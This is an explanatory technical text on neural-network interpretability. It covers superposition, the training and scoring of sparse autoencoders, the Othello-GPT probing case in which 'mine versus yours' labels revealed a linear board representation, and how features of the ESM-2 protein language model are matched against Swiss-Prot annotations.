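Superposition is the hypothesis that trained networks do what the model in this example does, and store more properties than they have dimensions by letting their directions overlap. A space of 4,096 dimensions holds at most 4,096 directions at right angles, but it holds vastly more that are nearly at right angles. If n directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the largest overlap between any two (the size of their dot product) is at least

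√((n − m) / (m(n − 1)))

For three directions in a plane this comes to 0.5, the overlap between directions 120 degrees apart. For 32,768 directions in 4,096 dimensions it is 0.015. Overlap causes interference, because reading the strength of one feature also picks up a little of every other active feature. If 50 other features were active at strength 1, each overlapping by 0.015 with a random sign, the unwanted contribution would typically be about 0.1. With thousands of active features it would obscure the signal, so the scheme works only if few features are active at once.

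Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small networks to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into an activation of two numbers and then rebuild them with a ReLU. When the features were active on most inputs, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest, much as principal component analysis would. When each feature was absent from 80 per cent of inputs, the network stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five in a pentagon. They caution that it is very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

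Sharing dimensions also affects what a linear probe can find. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, in which a single number h = f₁ − f₂ stores two yes/no features. Suppose each is present on 1 per cent of inputs, independently of the other. ReLU(h) recovers f₁ and ReLU(−h) recovers f₂, except on the one input in 10,000 that has both. This readout explains 99 per cent of the variance in each feature. The best linear prediction explains 50 per cent, however rare the features are. A linear probe for a feature's strength could therefore score poorly on a property that the activation encodes almost perfectly. A yes/no probe would do better because its cut-off filters out the interference, as the ReLU does.

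Researchers first proposed superposition to explain why single units in a network, called neurons, often respond to several unrelated things. But such neurons are weak evidence for superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that even without it, two features at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons would make each neuron respond to both. In either case, a decomposition has to search for directions instead of examining neurons one at a time.

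These directions needn't correspond to anything people understand. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. They decided against defining it as a property that humans can recognise. If AlphaFold, a model that predicts the shapes of proteins, had learned an important chemical structure, biologists might not understand it at first.

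### Training a sparse autoencoder

Finding the sparsest code for an activation normally takes a search, repeated for every activation. A sparse autoencoder replaces the search with one pass through a small network, as Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) explain in *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?*. The network has an encoder, which computes the strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from them. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, give the standard form:

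z = ReLU(W_enc (x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The matrix W_enc has one row for each feature. To compute a feature's strength, the encoder multiplies the feature's row by the activation, adds a constant and replaces a negative result with zero. Each row works like the weights of a probe, but is learned without labels. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary directions, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. The first part of the loss is the squared error between the original activation and x̂. The second, called the L1 penalty, grows with the strengths and pushes most of them to zero.

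If the encoder's rows and the decoder's columns are the three directions from the plane, and all constants are zero, the activation (−1, 1.73) gets scores of −1, 2 and −1. The ReLU turns these into 0, 2 and 0, and the decoder returns 2 × d₂, which is the original activation. A new autoencoder's weights don't yet match these directions. To train it, researchers run unlabelled inputs through the model, record the activations, and repeatedly adjust both matrices to lower the average loss.

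The L1 penalty makes every active feature come out too weak. For example, if the true strength is 2 and λ is 0.4, training minimises (2 − z)² + 0.4z, which is smallest at z = 1.8. (The directions also need a fixed length, or training could halve the strengths and double the directions, which would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction.) Gao and colleagues therefore prefer TopK, which keeps the k largest scores, sets the rest to zero and drops the penalty from the loss. It lets the researcher choose the number of active features directly, and in their tests it gave a lower error than the ReLU version at the same sparsity. However, it gives a simple input as many features as a complicated one.

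| Setting | Effect of raising it | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary size n | Lower error, more specific features | More computation and data, more features that never activate |
| Active features k (TopK) | Lower error | Features that are harder to describe by simple text patterns |
| Penalty λ (L1) | Fewer active features | Higher error, weaker strengths |

Many features in a large dictionary can stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it hasn't activated in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and without countermeasures they saw up to 90 per cent of features die. In a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4, trained on 40 billion tokens, they reduced this to 7 per cent by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a loss term that trains dead features to reconstruct the remaining error. The number of training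 tokens needed for GPT-4 grew roughly as the number of features to the power 0.65, so a dictionary 16 times larger needs about six times as many tokens.

More features reduce the error, but only up to a point. Gao and colleagues fitted a formula to their GPT-4 results, measuring error as a fraction of the error from always guessing the average activation. With 32 active features, the formula gives an error of about 0.36 for a million features and 0.30 for 16 million, and it never falls below 0.20 however large the dictionary becomes. They suggest that the activations may contain noise or other kinds of structure that a sparse sum can't capture. If a model encodes something unusual about an unfamiliar input, some of that information could be in the part the sum misses.

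A low error doesn't guarantee that the features mean anything. With enough features and k = 1, an autoencoder could rebuild every activation perfectly by placing meaningless directions everywhere in the space. Researchers therefore also test how well the model works when they replace its activations with the rebuilt ones. The result depends greatly on the measure. A common one compares the damage with the effect of setting the activation to zero, and on it the GPT-4 autoencoder scored 98.2 per cent. But zeroing the activation is so destructive that almost any substitute scores well by comparison. On the measure Gao and colleagues prefer, GPT-4 with the rebuilt activations predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing budget.

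Transcoders are similar to sparse autoencoders, but they use the activation at one layer to construct the output of a later one. Their features therefore describe a step of the model's computation as well as its result.

### From a feature to a name

Training produces numbered features with no descriptions. A researcher can name a feature by reading the inputs that activate it most strongly, but these can be misleading, because a feature may activate strongly on one kind of input and weakly on several. The researcher should therefore also read a random sample of the inputs that activate it more weakly.

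Dictionaries are usually too large for anyone to do this by hand. In *Position*, Peng and colleagues describe the common alternative. A language model receives some texts on which the feature is strong and some on which it is weak, and proposes a concept that separates them. A language model then marks which texts in a further sample contain the concept, and the researcher measures how well these marks agree with the feature. If she already has labels for some concepts, she can instead search the dictionary for the feature that best predicts each one, as Gao and colleagues did for 61 yes/no properties of text. With thousands of features to choose from, some will fit any set of labels by chance, so she needs to score the chosen feature again on examples she didn't use to choose it.

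A feature's description should cover all the texts that activate the feature and no others. Gao and colleagues report a feature that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An automatic scoring method gave a high score to a description that covered every use of "stop". Suppose the feature is active on 20 texts in a sample, and "stop" occurs in 100, including those 20. The description has a recall of 1.0, since it covers every text that activates the feature, but a precision of only 0.2, since only 20 of the 100 texts it covers activate the feature. A score that depends mostly on recall would be high even though the description is too broad.

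To measure precision and recall, Gao and colleagues used a method that needs less computation and describes features by word patterns. It shortens a text that activates the feature, cutting from the front for as long as the feature keeps at least half its strength. It then replaces each remaining word with a blank to see which ones matter. The description of one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while that of another had 0.06 and 0.05. The second feature may still respond to something definite that no short word pattern can express.

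Testing the name "zinc binding" requires labels, because somebody has to establish which of the held-out proteins bind zinc. These labels check a hypothesis that came from the activations, so the researcher needs fewer of them than she would to train a probe, and she can choose which proteins to label. For example, suppose a feature is active on 1,000 of 100,000 proteins. A laboratory tests 50 of the active ones and finds that 45 bind zinc, which suggests about 900 binders among the 1,000. It also tests 50 inactive ones and finds one binder, which suggests 1,980 binders among the 99,000 inactive proteins. The feature would then cover only 900 of 2,880 binders, or 31 per cent, and "some kinds of zinc binding" would be a better name. However, a sample of 50 inactive proteins is far too small to settle this, because if it had contained no binders, the estimate would have been 100 per cent. The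 researcher therefore needs to label more inactive proteins than active ones.

At 100 labels per feature, a dictionary of 16,000 features would need 1.6 million labels. For text, language models can supply them. For proteins, researchers usually compare features with existing databases, where the missing entries described in the previous section lower the score of a correct name. A feature that matches nothing in the databases can still be useful, because a laboratory can examine the inputs that activate it.

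A name that passes the test describes when the feature is active, but not whether the model uses it. For that the researcher changes the feature's strength and leaves the rest of the activation alone, including the error:

new x = x + (new z − old z) × d

Setting the strength to zero removes the feature, and setting it high forces the feature on. Peng and colleagues recount in *Position* that Anthropic forced on a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its models, and the resulting chatbot always worked the bridge into its answers. The warnings about steering with a probe's direction also apply here, because a change along d can affect overlapping features. Shi and colleagues add that a dictionary can preserve the model's behaviour without reproducing the computation behind it.

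### What the method assumes

The first assumption is sparsity. In the plane, an input with properties 1 and 2, each at strength 1, has the activation (0.5, 0.87). The encoder from the earlier example computes scores of 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so it detects the right two features but gives them half their true strength. A search for the sparsest code without negative strengths would recover the correct strengths of 1, 1 and 0, so the error comes from using a single pass. If all three properties are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activation is (0, 0), so no method can distinguish this input from one with none of the properties.

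Whether an encoder can isolate a concept also depends on the concept's geometry. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU feature is active on everything to one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. If a model encoded temperature along one direction, a single ReLU feature could pick out "hot" but not "lukewarm", which has other values on both sides. A TopK feature is active where its score is among the k highest, which gives it a wedge-shaped region. It can isolate concepts if each one occupies its own range of angles. The fixed k causes a second problem, because some concepts vary along many dimensions and others along one. On synthetic data, TopK reconstructed a concept poorly whenever the concept had more dimensions than k allowed.

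Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder that measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned reference points and lets the number of active features vary. It isolated clusters that the ReLU version couldn't. They argue that researchers should match the encoder to what they know about the activations, and don't claim that theirs suits every model. This advice is hard to follow for uncharacterised inputs, since little may be known about them. A group of features can also be less limited than a single feature. Peng and colleagues report that small sets of ordinary sparse features together traced curved arrangements for dates and colours.

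Even if the activations are sparse sums, a different dictionary might explain them equally well. Squires and Ravikumar adapt a classical theorem that rules this out under certain conditions. It uses a quantity called the spark, which is the smallest number of directions in the dictionary that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted combination of them, with no weight at zero, adds up to zero. Suppose every activation uses at most s directions. If two different codes gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero. This can't happen if

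spark > 2s

The theorem also shows that the dictionary itself is then unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. In the plane, any two of the three directions are independent, but all three add up to zero, so the spark is 3. With one active feature, the spark only has to exceed 2, so the dictionary is unique. With two, it would have to exceed 4, which is impossible in a plane.

The theorem also requires exact sums and data that cover the possible combinations of features. Ordinary training doesn't enforce the spark condition, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to sparse autoencoders. Rocchi and colleagues note that, in practice, small changes to the settings or the random starting weights can produce very different dictionaries with similar errors.

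A theorem by Peng and colleagues also compares dictionaries of different sizes. If some dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K features, and the data are rich enough, then any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least 2K features on some inputs. They explain the idea with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day might coin the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, she would also need a word like "nosidewalk". She would then have two words again, and her descriptions would be longer than if she had used "tree" and "sidewalk".

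Their main result concerns dictionaries too small to hold every true feature, which may include all dictionaries used in practice. Under suitable conditions, a dictionary with room for m features recovers every true feature whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all the true features ranked below m. This guarantee is weak, because if frequencies fall with the square of the rank, it covers a number of features proportional to the square root of m, or on the order of 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. Simulations recovered many more. The result also suggests that common features appear before rare ones, so a motif found in one obscure protein family might be missing from a dictionary trained on all proteins. Since only frequency in the training data matters, a researcher interested in that family could train the dictionary on more of its members.

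### Splitting and absorption

These theorems are hard to apply when one concept contains another, because the data don't cover all combinations. In a collection of texts about pets, every dog is a pet, so "dog" never occurs without "pet". Peng and colleagues consider what dictionaries of different sizes learn from a model that stores separate directions for "pet", "dog" and "cat". A dictionary with one feature learns a direction close to "pet", which is active on every pet. With two features, the best it can learn is "pet plus dog" and "pet plus cat", so no feature covers pets in general. This is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general feature with several specific ones. With three features, the dictionary can hold all three concepts.

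Absorption is a less visible version of the same problem. The general feature remains, but it stops activating on inputs that a specific feature already covers. Peng and colleagues' dictionaries for a Google text-embedding model contain an example, although their paper presents it as splitting. The table lists how often the feature for "begins with a" is active on inputs with four different beginnings.

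| Dictionary size | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

In the dictionary of 2,048 features, separate features for "ab", "ap" and "as" activate on most of these inputs in place of the general feature. The "ab" feature is active on 87 per cent of inputs that begin with "ab". If the researcher read only examples that begin with "ah", she would name the general feature "begins with a" and not notice the inputs where it fails to activate.

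The training objective rewards this behaviour. Suppose the activation for an input that begins with "ab" contains the general direction and the specific one, each at strength 1 and at right angles to each other. Two separate features incur an L1 penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along their sum reconstructs the activation just as well at strength √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ. Under TopK, the single feature takes up one of the k places instead of two.

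In the largest dictionary, the general feature is active again on nearly all the inputs. Peng and colleagues had predicted this from their theory, and they also found that the dip in the middle disappeared when they allowed the smaller dictionaries as many active features as the largest. Splitting may therefore come mostly from setting k too low. About 70 per cent of the directions in their dictionaries of 4,096 also had a close match in every larger size, so a larger dictionary does not replace everything in a smaller one. They tested two models that turn a whole text into one vector, and left tests on the activations inside language models to later work.

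## A board-game model probed with the wrong labels

A probe can mislead even when its labels are complete and correct. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a small language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. Two players place black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour.

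Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the model on 20 million games of random legal moves. It has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers. Its only input is a list of the squares played, in order, with no board, rules or colours. Yet its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error was still only 0.02 per cent after Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular move of the four possible openings.

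A short program can replay any list of moves and output the exact board, so Li and colleagues had as many correct labels as they wanted.

### Black, white or empty

They trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. A probe that always answered "empty" would be wrong 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the error rates at the best layer for each probe.

| Probe | Trained model | Untrained model |
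|---|---|---|
| Linear | 20.4% | 26.7% |
| Nonlinear (one hidden layer) | 1.7% | 25.4% |

The linear probe did only slightly better on the trained model than on the untrained one, while the nonlinear probe did far better. Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

They also tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted an activation until the nonlinear probe's output matched a board with one square changed, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on that board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. The conclusion about nonlinearity was still wrong, even though the probe had passed both a control and this intervention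 test.

The linear probes on the trained model had probably learned where the discs were and very little about their colours. Their error rates were between 20.4 and 23.1 per cent. About 47 per cent of the squares hold a disc, so a probe that detected every disc but guessed its colour at random would be wrong on half of these, or 23.5 per cent of all squares.

### Mine, yours or empty

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he found the problem. He noticed neurons that were active on every other move. One seemed to respond to a white disc on D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the opposite colours on even-numbered moves. These are the same pattern if each disc is labelled by whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

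Two moves show the difference. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black opens at C5, which traps the disc on D5 and turns it black. White then plays C6, which traps the same disc diagonally and turns it white again. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move, and "yours" if it belongs to the opponent.

| Square | After Black's move (White to play) | After White's move (Black to play) |
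|---|---|---|
| D4 | black, yours | black, mine |
| E4 | white, mine | white, yours |
| D5 | black, yours | white, yours |

The disc on D4 changes from "yours" to "mine" without being flipped, while the disc on D5 changes colour but stays "yours". For predicting legal moves, "mine" and "yours" are more useful than colours because the rules are the same for both players. Swapping all the colours and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so a model that uses "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules.

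The relation between the two sets of labels also explains why the linear probe failed. Let m be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", let t be 1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is, and let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one. Then

c = m × t

No weighted sum of m and t gives their product. This is the same difficulty as with the two facts A and B earlier, where a linear probe found nothing although the activation encoded both. A hidden layer with two ReLU units can compute the product exactly:

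m × t = ReLU(m + t) + ReLU(−m − t) − 1

Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had learned something like this. If so, the model computed whose disc was on each square, and the probe converted the answer into black or white. Comparison with an untrained network could not show that the probe was doing the conversion. The untrained network doesn't encode m, so a probe on it fails whether or not the trained model computes the colours itself.

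Nanda first trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves, which were both nearly perfect and had nearly opposite directions. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) then relabelled each square as the current player's, the opponent's or empty, and trained one linear probe on all moves. It was 99.6 per cent accurate at its best layer, compared with 75.0 per cent for a linear probe trained to predict black, white or empty, and 98.7 per cent for a nonlinear probe trained to do the same. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reached the same interpretation with a separately trained model, and reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a single-layer version.

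To test whether the model uses these directions, Nanda and colleagues steered it by adding the probe's direction for a square's desired state ("mine", "yours" or "empty") at every layer. They scored 1,000 cases the same way Li and colleagues did.

| Change to the board | Errors with no intervention | Errors with the nonlinear probe | Errors after adding a linear direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip a disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
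| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

The two interventions flip discs about equally well, so the earlier success could not have shown whether the encoding was linear. The new result is that a single addition is enough. This also supports the new labels, because if the model stored absolute colours, a direction that produced the mover's disc on Black's turns would produce the opponent's disc on White's. The model's attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions, also support them, since some attend only to the mover's own earlier moves and others only to the opponent's.

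Even the right labels don't describe everything the model does. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the correct legal moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that the model may use simpler rules late in the game, when most empty squares are legal moves. Changing the model's internal representation of the board late in the game still changed its predictions, with 0.112 errors on average, so it had not stopped using the board altogether.

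The first linear probe correctly indicated that the model does not encode black and white linearly. The mistake was to conclude that the model had no linear representation of the board at all. More games or more careful labelling would not have exposed this mistake, because the labels followed the way people describe an Othello board. The linear representation was not obvious in advance, either. Nanda reports that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted a hidden linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear one.

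### Scoring a decomposition against the board

Nanda found the better labels by looking at what activated a neuron, before he had a property to probe for. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can apply the same approach to thousands of features at once. Board games are a good test of this because they are more complex than synthetic data with known features, but researchers can still check the results against the board.

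Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 sparse autoencoders on Othello-GPT and as many on a chess model of the same size. Each autoencoder had a dictionary of 4,096 or 8,192 features. They trained the autoencoders without labels, then used labels to score them on two measures.

Coverage measures how well single features match single facts about the board, such as "my knight is on f3". It is the F1 of the best-matching feature for each fact, averaged over all the facts. Board reconstruction measures how well the features together determine the board. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find the facts that each feature predicted with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they marked a fact as true whenever any feature that predicted it was active, and computed the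 F1 of the resulting board.

| Score | Sparse autoencoder, untrained model | Sparse autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The autoencoders' features together encode most of the board state, but individual features rarely correspond to single squares. Many respond to a configuration, such as a white pawn on e4 with a white knight on f3. Suppose a square is "mine" in 100 positions, and ten features are each active in a different ten of them and nowhere else. Each feature has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.1, so the best F1 is 0.18 and coverage is poor. But the ten features together identify all 100 positions, so reconstruction is perfect.

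Karvonen and colleagues take the probes' higher scores as a sign that the autoencoders miss some of the information in the activations. Part of the gap may come from the scoring, however, because a probe can weigh all 512 numbers for each square, while an autoencoder's feature counts only as on or off. The gap also varies by concept. In chess, one feature matched "the player to move is in check" perfectly. For forks, in which one piece attacks several others at once, the best feature had an F1 of 0.38, compared with 0.68 for the probe.

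A high score doesn't always show that the model has learned something. For "the player to move has a queen", the reconstruction score was 0.97 on the trained chess model and 0.95 on an untrained one. Queens tend to leave the board as the game goes on, so whether a player still has one can mostly be predicted from the length of the game. For similar reasons, Karvonen and colleagues ignored chess pieces on their starting squares. Including those pieces raised the score of an autoencoder on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, from 0.01 to 0.52.

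In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) rescored eight sparse autoencoder designs on Othello-GPT, including several of Karvonen and colleagues' dictionaries. All had 8,192 features, with 184 to 260 active on a typical activation. Reconstruction scores still ranged from 0.464 to 0.938, so design matters a great deal. Unsupervised measures may not reveal which dictionary is better. Karvonen and colleagues found that their larger dictionaries scored higher than the smaller ones when tested against the board, but looked no better on sparsity or on how well the model worked with the rebuilt activations. A researcher studying unannotated proteins would have only unsupervised measures.

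Cao and colleagues also found that the Othello coverage score can't reach 1. The calculation divides by 192 facts but leaves out the 64 about empty squares, so the highest possible score is 128/192, or 0.667. They kept the uncorrected scale so their values could be compared with the earlier ones. If the 0.52 in the table has the same limit, the corrected value is 0.78, and the gap to the probe's score shrinks by more than half. The limit may not apply to that value, because Karvonen and colleagues describe an average over 128 facts, which would not have it.

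Othello is also a hard case for a method that assumes sparsity. After 30 moves there are 34 discs on the board, so a dictionary with one feature per disc would need 34 active features. Features that each cover several discs reduce that number, which may be why configurations are so common. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) found that dictionaries for an Othello model with 128-number activations sometimes used nearly 128 features at once, compared with a typical 10 to 20 for a 512-number layer of a language model. The scores on Othello may therefore understate what sparse autoencoders can do on text. According to the title of a 2024 report by Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, sparse autoencoders find only 9 of 180 board-state features in OthelloGPT. That is a much harsher result, but such a count depends on how close a match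 has to be, whereas coverage gives credit for partial matches.

In *How GPT learns layer by layer*, Du, Hong and colleagues (2025) conclude that decomposition with sparse autoencoders gives more robust insight than linear probes, because maps of the autoencoders' features show clearer patterns on the board. But the maps for the two methods measure different quantities, so they can't show which method is more robust. The autoencoder maps count features that predict a square's state with a ROC-AUC above 0.7, while the probe maps count neurons whose weights point in a similar direction to the probe's. Du and colleagues also found features that seemed to track stable discs, which no later move can flip, but the results varied with the random starting weights. They acknowledge that these features may respond to arrangements of edges and corners instead.

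Cao and colleagues compared labelled and unlabelled methods on a different task, detecting illegal moves. A linear probe trained on labelled legal and illegal moves reached a ROC-AUC of 0.94. Their unsupervised detector measures how much the activation changes from one move to the next, and flags changes that are unusually small compared with legal games at the same stage. It scored 0.68 on the activations and about 0.75 on the feature strengths of the best autoencoder. The improvement is modest, and the 0.75 is the highest of eight results on the same games. The detector also needs games known to be legal, which is a weak kind of label.

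### Features that follow the player to move

The autoencoders seem to have found the right variables. Karvonen and colleagues report that interpretable features usually describe the board relative to the player whose turn it is, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". One chess feature was active for a knight on e2 when Black was to move and for a knight on e7 when White was. In both cases, the feature may represent an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square in front of the opponent's back rank.

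Karvonen and colleagues already knew about the original mistake, so these results can't show that the features would have corrected it. They scored Othello squares as "mine" or "yours" and used activations only from just before White's moves, when "mine" always means white.

Suppose the researchers had instead scored all moves against black, white and empty, and the dictionary contained a perfect feature for "F5 is mine". The disc on F5 would be black in about half the positions where the feature is active, and the feature would be active in about half the positions where that disc is black. Its precision, recall and F1 for "F5 is black" would therefore all be about 0.5. Since reconstruction required a precision of 0.95, the researchers might have concluded that the dictionary had missed the colours, just as the linear probe seemed to.

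Reading the feature's examples could have corrected this, but only if the researchers also noted whose turn it was. Otherwise, they would see F5 occupied every time, by black and white discs about equally often, and might name the feature "F5 is occupied". That label would have a precision of 1.0, a recall of about 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67, which is higher than the score for either colour.

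## Protein features that match no database entry

In the Othello experiments, researchers could check every feature against the true state of the board. Protein databases contain only what people have established or inferred so far. A feature that matches no entry might therefore be a discovery, or it might be something biologists know well but no curator has recorded.

### ESM-2 and Swiss-Prot

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists write it as a string of letters, each standing for one of the 20 common types. ESM-2 is a family of language models from Meta that learns from such strings alone. The models range from 8 million to 15 billion parameters, according to *PLM-interact*, which builds on one of them.

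Models of this kind are trained to predict hidden amino acids from the rest of the sequence, with 15 per cent typically hidden, as *Integrating Protein Language Models with Multimodal Embeddings to Accelerate Function Prediction* explains. *A survey of downstream applications of evolutionary scale modeling protein language models* gives the penalty for each hidden position as −ln of the probability that the model assigns to the true amino acid. This penalty has the same form as a probe's.

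This procedure uses no explicit information about what a protein does, but a protein's function affects its sequence. An enzyme that needs a certain amino acid to hold a metal ion will have it in nearly every species, and two amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together over evolution. A model that learns these patterns makes better predictions. Its features should therefore mostly reflect patterns that evolution has preserved, whether or not anyone can explain them.

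Swiss-Prot is the reviewed part of UniProt, a public protein database. Its curators label stretches of a protein's sequence, for example as a binding site or a domain (a distinct structural or functional unit). The unreviewed part, TrEMBL, relies on automatic annotation.

Experimental evidence covers only a small share of known proteins (0.4 per cent in the count of microbial genes mentioned earlier). Coverage is also limited for motifs, the short sequence patterns that often mark a functional site. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* reports that the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database had only about 350 curated motifs in 2025. To find a motif by experiment, biologists must first locate regions in several proteins that share a function, then align them to find what their sequences have in common. Programs trained on known motifs can speed up the search,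 but they are biased towards similar ones. *MotifAE* therefore looks for motifs in a protein language model without supervision.

### Scoring features against 433 concepts

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) decomposed the smallest ESM-2 model, which has six layers and represents each amino acid with 320 numbers at each layer. They trained sparse autoencoders with an L1 penalty on five million protein sequences and learned a dictionary of 10,240 features for each layer.

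Simon and Zou used no labels in training, but they did use them to choose a dictionary. For each layer, they trained 20 autoencoders with different settings and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot on a sample of proteins. Using labels this way was reasonable, since Karvonen and colleagues found on board games that unsupervised measures can fail to show which dictionary is better. But it selects for features that match known biology, and the dictionary that does best on known concepts may not be the best for finding unknown ones.

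To score the features, they took 50,000 Swiss-Prot proteins and 433 annotated concepts, and counted a feature as matching a concept if its F1 was above 0.5 on both halves of the data. They had to change the usual definition of recall first. One feature was active on just two amino acids in each of the 45 tyrosine recombinase domains in the test set, and nowhere else. Its precision was perfect. But the annotation covers the whole domain, which is much longer, so the feature's recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. Simon and Zou therefore measured recall by domain:

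precision = correctly active amino acids / all active amino acids

recall = domains with at least one correctly active amino acid / all domains

By this definition, the feature's recall and F1 are both 1. The change is sensible, because a feature that reliably finds a domain shouldn't be penalized for not covering all of it. But it also allows a matched concept to be much broader than the feature. Here the match is "tyrosine recombinase domain", which is where the feature is found, but a description of the feature itself would name the two conserved positions.

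| Best layer | Units per layer | Matches with F1 above 0.5 | Concepts matched, of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons of ESM-2 | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| Features, trained model | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Features, model with shuffled weights | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

These figures come from the preprint. *Nature Methods* published the final version in 2025. *From conservation scores to language models* (Bulloni, Vescio and colleagues, 2026) cites that version for 2,309 features instead of 2,548, with the same 46 neurons and 143 concepts.

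There are 50 times as many matching features (2,309) as matching neurons, partly because the dictionary has 32 times as many units. The share of units that match rises from 14 per cent for neurons to 23 per cent for features. The increase in matched concepts from 15 to 143 is better evidence that the features capture biology that single neurons don't.

The shuffled model in the last row is the control. Simon and Zou scrambled the values within each of ESM-2's weight matrices, which destroys what the model learned in training, and repeated the procedure. The resulting dictionaries had hundreds of features for individual amino acid types, such as glycine, because a network with random weights still preserves the identity of its input. They had none for any of the biological concepts. Simon and Zou tried only six settings per layer for the shuffled model, compared with 20 for the real one, but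 that can hardly explain the difference between zero and thousands. So the concept features depend on what ESM-2 learned, not just on having a large dictionary.

The control does not measure how much the dictionary's own training contributed. Scoring 10,240 random directions in the trained model's activations would measure this.

The gap between neurons and features is evidence of superposition, but not as strong as Simon and Zou take it to be, because 143 concepts could fit into 320 dimensions at right angles to one another. Neurons can also respond to several unrelated things without superposition.

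Some annotations are also broader than the features they match, and others are narrower. The 2,309 matches cover 143 concepts, an average of about 16 features per concept. Three features that match kinases (enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules) respond to different parts of the same binding site. Another three match one type of beta barrel, a cylinder-shaped structure that bacteria use to take up nutrients. One of them responds only to that type and has an F1 of 0.998. The other two, with F1 scores of 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels in general, so the label is too narrow for them.

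### Why most features have no match

Simon and Zou report that Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 per cent of features. This seems to conflict with the 2,548 matches, which would be 25 per cent of the 10,240 features. The difference probably arises because they count pairs of a feature and a concept, so a feature that matches two concepts counts twice.

The model they used is very small, and a larger one matches more concepts but still leaves most features without a label. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applied the same scoring to 476 concepts, with dictionaries of 20,480 features and 100 active at a time. A TopK dictionary for the 8-million-parameter model matched 95 concepts, and one for a 3-billion-parameter model matched 233, or 49 per cent. But the larger model's dictionary had only 2,461 matching pairs of features and concepts,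 so at most 12 per cent of its features matched any concept.

The scoring leaves many familiar things unmatched, so the remaining features should not be read as a stock of unknown biology. For example, a feature might be active on only one subfamily of kinases. If that subfamily makes up a quarter of all kinase domains, the feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.4, so it counts as unmatched. Even a perfectly precise feature must be active on more than a third of a concept's domains to count as matched.

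Simon and Zou also tested features against only part of what Swiss-Prot records. They left out concepts with too few examples, so a feature for a rare but well-described domain had nothing to match. They didn't use Swiss-Prot's entries for DNA-binding regions, regions that cross cell membranes, catalytic activity, or Gene Ontology function.

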